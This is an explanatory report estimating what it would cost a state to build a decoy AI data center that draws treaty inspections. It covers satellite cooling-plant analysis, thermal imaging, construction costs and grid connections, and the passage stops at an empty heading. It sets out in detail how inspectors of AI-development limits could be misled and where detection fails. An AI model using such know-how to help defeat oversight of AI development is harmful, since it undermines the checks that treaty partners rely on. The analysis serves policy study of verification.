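# What a Decoy AI Data Center Would Cost to Build, and What It Would Cost to Inspect

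## What a decoy data center is and what it has to achieve

An AI data center is a building, or part of one, that houses the specialized processors (AI chips) used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual chip for comparisons. The chips sit in servers, the servers sit in racks, and fast network links join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on a single model. The equipment that keeps them running includes a grid connection or private power plant, transformers, backup generators and a great deal of cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The usual measure of a site's size is its IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW).

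A decoy facility is a site that a state makes look like a secret, treaty-breaking AI data center to draw an inspection. No treaty in force as of October 2026 appears to limit AI development and send inspectors into data centers. There are only proposals, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set numerical limits on computing.

Those limits mostly concern the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The strictest of the four proposals would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest would set the limit at 10²⁷. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, estimate that training the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10²⁵. Verification proposals concentrate on large sites mainly because runs of this size need many chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues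 (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and argue that policing anything smaller could intrude on consumer hardware.

Large sites are also easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They cite an image classifier that detected every facility above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A violator might therefore prefer small sites, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could link twenty clusters of 5,000 chips each and train across them at a tolerable penalty. A decoy, however, has to be big enough to stand out, because it can't waste inspectors' time unless they notice it.

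### How an undeclared site comes under suspicion

Under most of these schemes, a state would declare its AI data centers, and the other parties would look for signals of any it had left out. A signal is anything an outside observer can detect that points to a working AI data center. Wasil and colleagues list five ways to collect signals that need little or no access from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

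A typical case might start with an image of a building whose cooling plant is unusually large for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters of floor but need cooling towers or large chillers of a kind that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have. An analyst would then check whether the building gives off heat and whether the local utility supplies a load that stays flat day and night, as a data center's does. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, so the power record alone is weak evidence. Customs records might show more chips entering the region than its declared sites could use, and an informant might describe what the trucks delivered.

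A decoy depends on some of the world's AI chips being unaccounted for. If every chip had a known location, an undeclared building could not be hiding any, and its chillers would not raise suspicion. The chip account, a running tally of who owns these chips, has a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from counts by the research group Epoch AI, report 20.2 million frontier chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

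Up to this point, the inspecting side can use remote checks, which test a suspicion without entering the site, such as a new satellite image or a request for records. If doubt remains, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects, whether or not the site was on the declared list. Wasil and colleagues take this model from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

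### Hidden facilities, decoys and compliance dummies

Three kinds of deception are easy to run together here.

| | What is inside | What the inspectors are meant to believe | How long the deception has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facility | Working AI chips that nobody declared | Nothing here is worth a visit | As long as the chips run |
| Decoy facility | Few AI chips or none | A secret AI data center is here | Until inspectors enter |
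| Compliance dummy | Fake equipment at a declared site | The declared chips are still in place | Through the visit, and through every later one |

The last column matters most for cost. A compliance dummy, such as the dummy servers at issue in the Supermicro export-control case, has to fool an inspector standing within arm's reach. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an inspector picking out a particular chip, comparing its serial number with the one on record, and looking for physical tampering. The serial number is often burned into the chip and can be read both by eye and by software. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds random sampling, so that the host cannot know which items the inspectors will choose. Fooling a video inspection would cost less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that real-time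 deepfakes could replace a camera feed with images of a compliant facility, and proposes cameras that carry a cryptographic identity certificate in their hardware.

None of this applies to a decoy. It needs no serial numbers and perhaps no chips, because any inspector who went inside would see that it was fake anyway. Its owner pays only for what outsiders can detect.

An inspector who finds an empty hall can tell that no chips are there that day, but not whether the host removed them the week before. Arms-control treaties use short-notice inspections partly to prevent such removals. If the notice is long, people may keep arguing about a decoy after the visit, even if the host does nothing further.

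### What the verification literature says about decoys

The main studies of AI verification concern hidden facilities. Wasil and colleagues define a verification method on the assumption that one party is trying to hide unauthorized data centers or training. Every evasion technique in their tables, from underground halls to shell companies and doctored logs, conceals or disguises a real violation. They also warn that whistleblowers may supply false information, and that chips which report violations automatically are hard to tune to catch cheating without raising false alarms, but neither warning concerns a site built to mislead. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. A building with no chips fits none of these categories. Their catalog, which also covers Harack and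 colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), has no heading for telling a fake site from a real one.

Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary might spend billions of dollars subverting verification, though the spending they describe goes into covert violations. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspect sites as a supplementary mechanism for finding hidden clusters. They include the false-alarm rate among their criteria for judging a mechanism, and they devote an appendix to acting on ambiguous findings. Both concerns grow if someone causes false alarms on purpose.

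Because of the emphasis on hiding, the classifier result above is a true-positive rate, the share of real data centers that the method finds. It doesn't measure how often the method would mistake a decoy for a real site, and a method could find every real site while also flagging every fake. No one seems to have published an estimate of what a decoy would cost, so any figure has to come from component prices, verification studies and comparable cases.

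One could defend the neglect by citing Scher and Thiergart, who doubt that searching for secret data centers will ever contribute much to verification and would rather track chips from the factory onward. If they are right, a decoy attacks a part of the system that matters little. Koopmanschap and Barten disagree, at least in emphasis, because they think the success of verification depends on finding hidden capacity. They add that once a regime controls all new chips, it needs this search only when the agreement begins. Decoys would therefore be most useful in a treaty's opening years, while millions of older chips still lack a confirmed location.

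### Three levels of imitation and a reference site

A decoy's cost depends on how many checks it has to withstand. A visual decoy looks right in images, with suitable buildings, cooling plant and electrical equipment. An operating decoy also draws power and gives off heat. A documented decoy also has matching deliveries, fiber connections and staff.

A visual decoy only has to look like some sort of data center, because satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Its weakness is power monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is independent of imagery, so combining the two narrows the list of candidates more than either does alone. But a lack of heat does not prove that a site is a decoy, because a genuine site still waiting for its chips is also cold. An analyst who sees no heat may therefore put a decoy on a watch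 list instead of ruling it out.

All worked examples use one reference site with 100 MW of IT power. That is ten times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. It also lies near the top of the range, 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might still hide a real facility, so that a suspicion about it would be credible. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. By simple division, 100 MW would supply some 77,000 of them, or about one in thirteen of the million chips that may be missing from the world's accounts. (Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip would give 100,000.)

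A rough calculation shows why such a site would worry a treaty partner if it were real. If each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40 percent of that, the reference site would pass the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, in about nine hours. It would reach 10²⁵ in just under four days and 10²⁷ in a little over a year.

### What a decoy can take from the other side

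The inspecting side could lose money, inspectors' time, political credit, and some of its limited number of visits. It could also lose weeks or months while a real violation continues elsewhere.

Wasil and colleagues describe thorough data center inspections as very resource-intensive, and people who can examine AI hardware for signs of tampering are presumably scarce. Permitted visits may be even scarcer. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Under a similar cap, three decoys that each drew a visit would use up a sixth of the year's inspections. The comparison is loose, since New START inspectors followed a fixed routine of counting and checking declared weapons, but states that dislike intrusive visits would have the same reason to limit them.

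The loss of political credibility is harder to measure. A government that demands entry and finds nothing, as the United States did at the North Korean tunnels of Kumchang-ri in 1999, may have more trouble persuading others the next time. Wasil and colleagues note that the source of an intelligence finding is often classified, which makes the finding a poor basis for open discussion. The accuser may have to choose between exposing a source and asking others to take the finding on trust.

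Delay could be most useful to a state that is cheating elsewhere. Under the reference site's assumptions, a hidden facility with 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, so a decoy that occupies the inspectors for a month could cover one forbidden run of that size. The host can prolong the delay by haggling over access, but it cannot safely refuse access altogether. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

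### The cost ratio

To compare the two sides' spending, divide one by the other:

cost ratio = deceiver's cost per decoy ÷ inspecting side's cost of resolving it

Above 1, the decoy costs more than it inflicts. Below 1, the deceiver comes out ahead on money alone.

The relevant cost to the deceiver is the marginal cost, meaning what the deception adds to spending that would have happened anyway. As an invented example, suppose a state spends $200 million on a shell and its cooling plant, including $150 million on things it would have needed anyway for an ordinary data center two years later. The decoy has cost it $50 million, plus whatever it lost by building early. If the other side spends $20 million to find out whether the site is a decoy, the ratio of the deceiver's cost to the inspector's is 2.5, leaving aside the loss from building early. Using total cost would give a ratio of 10 and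 overstate the deceiver's cost fourfold.

Using existing industry can lower the marginal cost further. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A state that already runs a mine of that size pays nothing extra for the mine's heat or flat electrical load. The inspecting side's costs should be counted the same way. Its satellites would be in orbit with or without the decoy, so only the additional images, analysis and travel count.

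The ratio leaves out delay and lost credit unless someone puts a price on them, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove that a decoy isn't worth building. A state with billions to spend on evading a treaty might accept a ratio of 5, or even 50, to gain one undisturbed month.

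## The cost of buildings and cooling plant that look right from above

Pricing a visual decoy starts with the features that image analysts look for. Epoch AI, which maintains a database of large AI data centers, lists three in its *Methodology* that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. The second is a row of diesel backup generators alongside the building. The third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid.

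### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units, and count and measure the fans on each. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and from the size and type of a unit it estimates how much heat the unit can remove. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

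The overhead corrects for heat that doesn't come from the computing equipment, such as heat from power supplies and lighting.

An image of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their combined capacity is 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit document. If the overhead factor is 1.2, the 100 MW reference site would need 120 MW of cooling, or four towers of this kind. Air-cooled chillers, the main alternative, take up much more space. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a long row of them, each with 24 small fans.

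Estimates based on the specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same unit harder or more gently. Epoch AI's model has done better in practice, with results between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates where these were available, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have a true IT power between about 71 and 140 MW.

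That error rate applies to real data centers. Counting fans gives an estimate of how much heat the cooling plant could remove, and converting that to computing power assumes that the building is full of chips. The assumption is reasonable for a commercial site, since few companies buy chillers years before they need them. It is wrong for a decoy, and a more accurate model of the cooling equipment would not correct the error.

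Epoch AI's larger mistakes have come from misreading the equipment. It first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing the estimate with the building's size exposed the error, and the same comparison might expose a decoy whose cooling plant was out of proportion to its building. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Such a design is more useful to someone hiding a facility than to someone building a decoy, who would presumably copy a design that analysts recognize.

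Epoch AI rarely works from images alone. It usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or an older database, and it checks the fan count against building permits and company statements. Even so, it estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The figure was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Analysts would have far less to check the fan count against at a secret site in a country that publishes no permits, so a decoy there would be easier to believe at no extra cost to its owner.

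### Ajman and Colossus

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization with long experience of reading satellite images of nuclear sites, compare satellite images of data center sites with what companies said they were building. One covers a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which is the same size as the reference site, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. The image shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that points to a data center.

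In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Still, the images showed that the announcement was false or at least premature.

Overhead images can show the inside of a building only before the roof goes on. FAS notes that an image taken then can show the foundations and even how the rows of racks will run. A decoy built from scratch is exposed in the same way, and an analyst with a series of images might notice that the floor doesn't suit heavy racks. Once the building is finished, there is little left to see except vehicles, which show only that staff are probably present.

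The other case is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's cooling model put its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW. Counting objects worked better than estimating power. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines on the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

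FAS doubts that analysts can find large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to pick out and a substation next door may serve someone else. For the same reasons, a visual decoy in an industrial district might go unnoticed unless something else, such as a tip, pointed analysts toward it.

### What a real site would cost

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networking, and $12 billion for construction, including land and utility works. The reference site is a tenth of that size, so its share would be $2.6 billion for servers and networking and $1.2 billion for construction. These figures assume that costs rise in proportion to size, but Epoch AI cautions that the step from 100 MW to 1 GW is "not totally linear." A smaller site probably costs somewhat more per megawatt.

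A visual decoy avoids the $2.6 billion entirely. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, breaks down the cost of American projects, which helps show how much of the remaining $1.2 billion the decoy also avoids. In a liquid-cooled data center, the type that suits dense racks of AI chips, the shell and architectural work account for only 9 percent of the cost. Mechanical plant, mostly cooling, accounts for 33 percent, electrical plant for 48 percent, and the main contractor's site costs and fees for the last 10 percent. In an air-cooled building, the shell accounts for 14 percent and the mechanical plant for 22 percent.

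In the firm's 2025 index, air-cooled buildings in the American cities listed cost from $9.5 million per megawatt in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $13.3 million in Silicon Valley, and liquid cooling adds 7 to 10 percent. Meta is building its Prometheus data center near Columbus, Ohio, where the figure is $9.8 million. In China, a low-cost build is $5.6 million per megawatt, a mid-range one $7.1 million and an expensive one $8.6 million, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported by TechNode Global.

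The table applies the American liquid-cooled shares to 100 MW in both countries. The American column uses the Columbus price plus 8.5 percent for liquid cooling, and the Chinese column uses the middle price. All the dollar amounts are calculated from those inputs.

| Item | Share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and architectural work | 9% | $96 million | $64 million |
| Cooling and other mechanical plant | 33% | $351 million | $234 million |
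| Generators and other electrical plant | 48% | $510 million | $341 million |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | $106 million | $71 million |
| Total | 100% | $1,063 million | $710 million |

Land is extra in the American column, because Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* excludes it, along with site works and utility works. Cushman & Wakefield's guide for the United States and Canada, as CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* summarizes it, puts land at 7 percent of the cost of building on a new site. Seven percent of Epoch AI's $1.2 billion is $84 million, which brings the American total to about $1.15 billion. Epoch AI's figure also covers substations, so the two estimates roughly agree. (They aren't independent, since Epoch AI takes its building costs from Turner & Townsend's index.)

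Prices have risen since that index. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (2026) reports that over the past year prices rose 4.5 percent for cooling and refrigeration equipment, 8.5 percent for switchgear and 22.5 percent for steel. A builder starting now would probably pay more than the table suggests, but assuming the wrong city would cause a larger error. Cushman & Wakefield's American figures range from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, or $890 million to $2.33 billion for the reference site.

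The cheapest American build in that range costs slightly more than an expensive Chinese one, although the two Cushman & Wakefield guides may not count the same items. The gap may also be smaller for a decoy than for a whole building. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) finds that construction costs differ by 26 percent between the cheapest and most expensive European countries, but the cost of owner-supplied equipment differs by only 8 percent because manufacturers sell it on a world market. If the same holds for China, its cost advantage is mostly in labor and buildings, whereas a convincing decoy consists mostly of equipment. However, KPMG's data come from developed economies, and Chinese manufacturers may sell chillers and generators for less at home.

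### The price range of a visual decoy

The cheapest option is a bare shell whose outdoor units are empty casings. The shell, including its share of the contractor's costs, costs about $106 million in the United States and $71 million in China. The casings, which have no published price, are extra. The most expensive option is a complete data center without servers, which costs $1.06 billion in the United States and $710 million in China. A shell with real cooling units and generators outside but little inside falls between the two in cost.

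The cost guides do not show how much of the plant stands outdoors, so the middle version rests on two assumptions: half of the mechanical plant and a quarter of the electrical plant are visible from above, and the contractor's costs shrink in proportion.

| Version of the decoy, without land | United States | China | Share of a real American site's $3.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare shell with empty casings | $106 million plus casings | $71 million plus casings | 3% plus casings |
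| Shell with real outdoor plant | $443 million | $296 million | 12% |
| Complete building without servers | $1,063 million | $710 million | 28% |

The middle figure depends a good deal on how much of the plant is assumed to be outdoors. If a quarter of the mechanical plant and a tenth of the electrical plant were outside, the American price would be about $260 million. If three quarters of the mechanical plant and half of the electrical plant were outside, it would be about $680 million. A design with cooling towers would tend toward the lower figure, since its chillers are usually indoors, hidden from satellites.

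Shell prices are uncertain too. The landlord Digital Realty says its American data centers cost about $13.3 million per megawatt on average, with the shell accounting for 20 to 25 percent of construction costs (Gittelsohn and Ma 2025, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*). At 100 MW that is $266 million to $333 million, about three times the shell price in the table, and it would raise the cost of the middle version to between $600 million and $670 million. The difference may come partly from what each source counts as a shell and partly from the size of the building. Digital Realty's 48 MW building in Santa Clara has 40,000 square meters of floor, and the 100 MW site at Ajman has a footprint of 100,000 square meters. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100s, the reference site's 77,000 chips would fit in little more than 15,000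 square meters, so a decoy's owner could choose a compact building that still looked right.

Outdoor plant accounts for about three quarters of the cost of the middle version. In the complete building, the largest item is electrical plant, most of which stands indoors and does not appear in satellite images. A state that wanted only to deceive satellites would have no reason to buy the indoor equipment. It might buy it if it also wanted the decoy to draw power, or if it planned to use the building later as an ordinary data center. In the second case, most of the money would not count as a marginal cost of the decoy.

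The outdoor plant keeps some of its value even if the building never opens. Cushman & Wakefield reports waits of 60 to 100 weeks for new generators, so a seller with unused ones should find buyers. If the owner recovered half the price of the outdoor plant, the middle American version would cost about $150 million less. The same waits make it hard to put up a decoy at short notice. According to FAS, a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, although *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports builds of 100 MW in 12 months in China.

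### Buildings that already stand empty

A state that owns an idle data center has already paid for most of the buildings and cooling plant. By using it as a decoy, the state gives up the income it could earn from putting the building to work. Epoch AI spreads a facility's cost over its life by charging 13 percent of the purchase price each year, which covers wear and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At that rate, keeping the complete Chinese building out of use for a year would cost about $92 million if a tenant wanted it, but the marginal cost would be close to zero if no tenant did.

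Chinese reporting suggests that some buildings have no tenant. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, counts more than 500 AI computing centers operating as of June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, and cites an estimate that average use is about 30 percent. One computing park in western China has a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, roughly the scale of the reference site, with equipment in fewer than 20 percent of its racks. The article attributes the problem to local governments measuring success by money invested and racks built. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from an Australian policy institute, reports that some sites in the national program that moved data centers to the energy-rich west now sit empty because they lack fiber, skilled staff and customers.

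However, the headline percentages are poor evidence of empty buildings. According to Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), the industry uses "utilization" in at least five senses, including the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines that are switched on, and how hard the chips work. Only a low figure for filled racks means an empty hall. In Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a Tencent Cloud manager gets his figure of 30 percent by multiplying the share of rated performance that chips deliver, about 60 percent, by the share of a full load they carry, about half. A building could score 30 percent on that measure with every rack full. The official estimate of 36.8 percent for 2025 likewise compares chip-hours used with chip-hours available. A site with full racks but low utilization holds real chips and might be a treaty problem in its own right, but it isn't a ready-made decoy.

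AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) recounts that Chinese outlets reported up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, a figure that reached English readers through MIT Technology Review. A later claim that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centers are idle lumps AI centers together with ordinary ones. Everlyn and colleagues, who have mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building, call the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. They put the country's data center capacity at over 24 GW, while TechNode Global reports a Cushman & Wakefield count of only 4.7 GW in operation. When estimates of the total differ fivefold, no one can say with confidence how many buildings are vacant. Even if only 2 percent of 24 GW stood empty, that would be 480 MW, or nearly five reference sites.

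In the United States, some buildings stand empty because they have no electricity. Gittelsohn and Ma describe two vacant data centers in Santa Clara, California, each with a planned capacity of 48 MW, which together almost equal the reference site. Both are waiting for a $450 million upgrade that the city's utility expects to complete in 2028. GovTech reports that Digital Realty's building has a finished exterior but no equipment. Turning a building like it into a visual decoy would still mean buying the outdoor plant, which would cost about $340 million for 100 MW on the assumptions above. An idle Chinese hall with its cooling already in place would not need that purchase.

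Empty buildings also raise false alarms when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a treaty were in force and one in ten of China's 500 centers had far more cooling plant than its declared chips needed. Analysts would have 50 suspicious sites before anyone had built a decoy. Under a cap of 18 visits a year, like New START's, inspectors would need almost three years to see them all, and a few deliberate decoys would be hard to tell from the rest. A government could create a decoy by failing to explain an idle hall. Because the hall was a failed investment, inspectors who went inside would find no evidence that anyone had meant to mislead them.

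The surplus also makes each decoy less effective. Analysts who know that a province has overbuilt will give less weight to another set of chillers there, and may instead inspect sites where other evidence is stronger. An idle building costs its owner little to use as a decoy, but its appearance alone may not draw an inspection.

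## The cost of a grid connection and of appearing to run

Outsiders can detect three differences between a working data center and an empty one. The working site draws a large, steady amount of electricity, gives off nearly all of it as heat, and runs fans to remove that heat. An operating decoy therefore needs a real electrical load, and this section estimates the cost of the power and the equipment to carry it.

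### Signs that a site is running

Ordinary satellite images show construction better than operation. FAS notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine the speed of their fans. An image can still show that a fan is turning, though not how much heat it removes. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, an annotated satellite view of a 133 MW site, cites colored motion artifacts on many cooling fans, plus cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. The artifacts appear because satellites usually record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves colored fringes. Turning fans are good evidence at a commercial site, where the operator has little reason to run them needlessly, but weaker evidence at a suspected decoy, which could run them with only a small part of the power a real site uses.

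The local utility is best placed to observe the load because its meters record consumption directly. Data centers have an unusually high load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, uses 90 percent to illustrate a high load factor and gives 25 percent as typical of many homes. According to a document on file with the Kentucky Public Service Commission, Amazon told Indiana's regulator to expect a load factor of up to 90 percent at a planned 2,250 MW site.

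A treaty partner can't read those meters without the utility's cooperation, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a serious limit when the host is hostile. They add that a site with its own generators can avoid using the utility. A state that owns the utility could also alter the records at almost no cost, but it couldn't alter a foreign satellite's heat measurements.

Sensors on the ground can pick up noise, vibration from compressors and fans, and electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known site, since the sensors have to be close to it. Even at close range, the signal may be ambiguous. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that transformers hum at twice the grid frequency, 100 or 120 hertz, and that ships' generators, wind farms and pumping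 stations produce energy in the same band. An infrared camera may be more useful where there is a clear line of sight. *The Urban Observatory* (2019) describes infrared imaging of a city skyline that showed, from a distance, individual ventilation outlets switching on and off. Such a camera could follow a site's cooling around the clock, which no satellite in the sources here can do.

### What thermal satellites can measure

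The free option is Landsat, an American satellite program. Its thermal images have a resolution of 100 meters per pixel and come every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat simulation. Each pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so a site with the same footprint as the one at Ajman would fill about ten pixels, and the most compact building for the reference site would fill one or two.

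Even at that resolution, a data center can stand out. Friedland (2025), in a University of Wisconsin–Madison poster, shows Landsat images from the first half of 2022 in which the QTS data center in Atlanta is visibly warmer than the buildings around it. But this is a single site, and Friedland already knew where it was. The comparison does not show how often a warehouse with a dark roof would look the same.

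*Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains that the "heat" in a thermal satellite image is the radiative temperature of whatever surfaces the sensor sees. A roof's temperature is therefore not a measure of the building's heat output. An empty building can look hot after a sunny morning, and a cooling tower sheds much of its heat as water vapor, which need not warm any visible surface. Night images reduce the effect of the sun but can still miss the heat lost as vapor, so analysts can't simply convert a surface temperature into megawatts. Comparing one roof with the next, or the same roof on different nights, is safer.

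HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters. About 800 of its pixels fit into one of Landsat's, enough to separate a chiller from the roof beside it. FAS expects useful signatures to be visible at this resolution but leaves testing this to future research. Teague and colleagues caution that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at roughly 3.7 to 5 micrometers, whereas measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for water vapor in the air. If the same holds over land, HotSat-2 will be better at showing which equipment is warm than how much heat it gives off.

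SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims more, promising to show which substation and cooling units are under load "regardless of weather." The weather claim is hard to accept because clouds block infrared light, and Teague and colleagues list cloud cover as a persistent gap in thermal monitoring. The company's showcase is also awkward for treaty purposes because it is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Another SatVu image, in Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, also shows a mine, with a demand of 700 MW. Both images are evidence that thermal satellites can see a large computing site at work, but also that a site can look like that without doing any AI work.

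Drones can take thermal images from closer range. SynMax, which sells thermal drone visits for $1,000, describes in *Beyond the Visual* a 52 MW unit at Red Oak, Texas, that an industry database listed as under construction. A drone found it running in January 2026, more than a month before its listed start date. Epoch AI also uses thermal drones to determine when sites begin operating, and journalists did something similar for PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See*. These flights require access to the airspace, which a state suspected of breaking a treaty could refuse.

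### The price of a connection

A grid connection has to carry the site's peak demand, including cooling and losses in the power equipment. Epoch AI assumes peak demand is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere, so the reference site would need a 120 to 140 MW connection.

xAI's site in Memphis gives an idea of what that involves. In July 2024 the local utility marked the location of a future 150 MW substation on a satellite image, and by May 2025 the new substation was delivering 142 MW. FAS reports that the utility was by then building another for a further 150 MW, due that autumn. A connection of the right size therefore took less than a year from the time the utility published its location. Elsewhere the wait is much longer, as at the two empty buildings in Santa Clara that are waiting for a grid upgrade in 2028. On-site generation may not be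 quicker. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), from a consulting firm, reports a wait of several years for gas turbines.

Public prices for grid connections are scarce. The engineering firm Commonwealth writes that a high-voltage substation and its transmission lines "can easily exceed $100 million." That is a round number from a company's website, and the true cost must depend heavily on the distance to the nearest suitable line. The connection should be added to the cost of construction because Turner & Townsend's prices leave out utility works. At $100 million, it would cost about 9 percent as much as a complete American building without servers.

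A grid connection also brings long-term obligations. E3 (2026), in an industry-funded summary, counts 25 utilities in 19 American states with special tariffs for data centers. These tariffs increasingly include minimum charges, long contracts and collateral, so a customer that reserves 140 MW has to pay for much of that capacity even if it uses little. Mondaq's *When the Bill Comes Due* says that Dominion, a Virginia utility, has proposed 14-year terms. If a decoy were needed for only six months, its owner would still owe more than 13 years of charges under such a contract, unless another customer took it over.

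A state that owns its utility could waive those charges, but someone would still have to pay for the substation. London Economics International (2025) says that if a utility's forecast is wrong and it expands for data centers that never come, its other customers probably pay for the expansion. For a state-run decoy, those customers are the state's own households and factories.

Applying for a grid connection costs far less than the connection itself, but an application is poor evidence that anyone will build. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) notes that speculative and duplicate applications inflate connection queues. An analyst who found an unexplained request for 140 MW would have many similar commercial requests to compare it with.

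### What else the grid capacity could have done

A decoy may force a real data center to wait if grid capacity is short, but not if there is capacity to spare. Such a delay could cost many times as much as the substation.

Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an American AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $850 million for the reference site. Presumably, an owner willing to pay this much expects to earn at least as much. But a delayed project doesn't lose the whole sum, because a company doesn't have to pay for chips it hasn't bought.

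The loss depends on how far the displaced project has advanced. Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the price of servers and networking as a cost each year, compared with 13 percent for the building, because servers wear out or become obsolete sooner. If the displaced owner has already bought everything, a year's delay wastes $780 million: $624 million on idle servers and networking ($2.6 billion × 0.24) and $156 million on the idle building and land ($1.2 billion × 0.13). The $156 million is slightly too high because Epoch AI treats land separately. If only the building is finished, the loss is $156 million. If construction hasn't begun, the loss may be close to zero.

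Two things make the high figure unlikely. A state that wanted to keep its chips busy would probably put the decoy where the grid had spare capacity, such as one of the energy-rich western provinces of China. And a treaty that limited AI development would reduce the demand for new data centers, which would free some of the capacity that is scarce today.

Transformers are a separate constraint because utilities need them even without new data centers. *Beyond the Headlines* cites a 2014 Department of Energy report that put the average age of large American transformers at 38 to 40 years. Buying transformers for a decoy would delay replacements elsewhere, but demand from utilities would also help the decoy's owner resell them afterward.

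### A year's electricity

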